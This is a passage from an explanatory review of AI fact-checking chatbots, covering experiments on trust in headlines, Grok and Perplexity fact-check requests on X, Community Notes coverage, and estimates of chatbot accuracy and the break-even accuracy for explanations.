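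*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a chatbot that can search the web. It ran on GPT-5.1 and gave a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable", a short explanation and, in most answers, at least three sources. The researchers made left-leaning and right-leaning versions by restricting the news sites each could search and instructing each to reflect its side's principles. Across two experiments, 705 people rated their trust in political headlines, questioned the chatbot about them and rated them again.

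Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. A politically distant chatbot was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from the user. This is a better result than DeVerna and colleagues', but as in their study, people's trust also shifted when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive. In earlier work that He and colleagues cite, mistaken warning labels lowered trust in accurate content, an effect researchers call tainted truth.

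The two experiments don't allow a direct comparison of old and new chatbots, because DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups, while He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation. Some people in the second experiment might have changed their ratings without a chatbot. The newer chatbot always gave reasons with its verdict, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the effect of the verdict.

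### Requests and notes on X

Many people already ask chatbots to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, which was 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those containing certain phrases, which implies a total of about 480,000. Not all of these were sincere. The language model they used to sort the requests classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. About 90% of the requests that Grok answered concerned whether a claim was true, and only 5% whether an image or video was authentic.

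Few of these posts get any other check. Of the 69,157 posts in *Asking Grok* (2026), only 7,745 overlapped with Community Notes activity. In Wack and Warren's data, 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for each displayed note. However, Grok's answers often reach few people, while a displayed note appears under the post for everyone.

Community Notes also can't help people who doubt a true post, because X doesn't display notes saying that a post is not misleading. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study. A chatbot can tell people that a post is true, and Grok did so for about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict.

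AI note writers could increase the supply of notes. The AI writer described in Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact Checking on Social Media* handles text, images and video, and searches the web and X before it drafts a note. In the trial from the first section, raters preferred AI notes to human ones, but a fluent note with a mistake could also get good ratings. AI writers working under the same display rule would still leave doubts about true posts unanswered.

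### How accurate the checks are

In Wack and Warren's *@Grok Is This True?*, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The figures in the first section, 54.5% and 64.0%, come from another version of the paper.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, because the fact-checkers can be wrong too. Suppose that every verdict is "true" or "false", that each fact-checker is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

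p² + (1 − p)²

and a chatbot with accuracy a agrees with a fact-checker with probability

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

If fact-checkers agree with each other 59.3% of the time, their estimated accuracy is p = 0.72. Grok's 57.9% agreement with them then gives it an estimated accuracy of a = 0.68, or 0.59 using the other version of the figures. If there is a third possible verdict and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the two estimates for Grok rise to 0.73 and 0.65. These figures are rough because fact-checkers probably make some of the same mistakes on difficult posts.

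The evidence for early 2026 comes from Wack and Warren, who asked Perplexity to judge posts that Grok had already assessed. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. When the two systems give opposite answers, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy on this sample can't be above 91%. It could be much lower, because both search the web and may repeat the same errors. Outside X, the reports by Huo and Full Fact conflict.

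These estimates put current tools above the break-even accuracy, the point beyond which an explanation improves on a bare verdict. The break-even accuracy is about 22% with the rates from Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations, 29% with those from Kim and colleagues' explanations without links, 55% with Warren and colleagues' explained verdicts and 57% with Kim and colleagues' explanations with links. For a tool that is right 70% of the time, the same rates imply that explanations raise users' accuracy by 1 to 8 points. The lower end of that range is similar to the small average effect in the meta-analyses.

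The margin is small if some mistakes do more harm than others. If following a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the two highest thresholds rise to about 80%. Grok's estimated accuracy in 2025 is below that, and its accuracy in 2026 may or may not reach it. Better models make fewer mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that they give more convincing reasons for their remaining wrong answers, which would also raise the threshold.

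Overall accuracy also hides how well AI does on the claims that people most need to check. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against trusting Grok for a single check on fast-moving news or images of conflict, even though its verdicts may be right more often than wrong at scale. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of images recycled from earlier wars and AI-generated footage of fake strikes. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far greater in volume and reach in the war that began in February 2026.

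None of these sources reports accuracy separately for breaking claims. If a tool were right only half the time on such claims, a good explanation would only make people more likely to follow a verdict that was no better than chance. Other fact-checks may not exist yet, either. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's study that got a Community Note, the first note typically came half an hour after someone had asked Grok.
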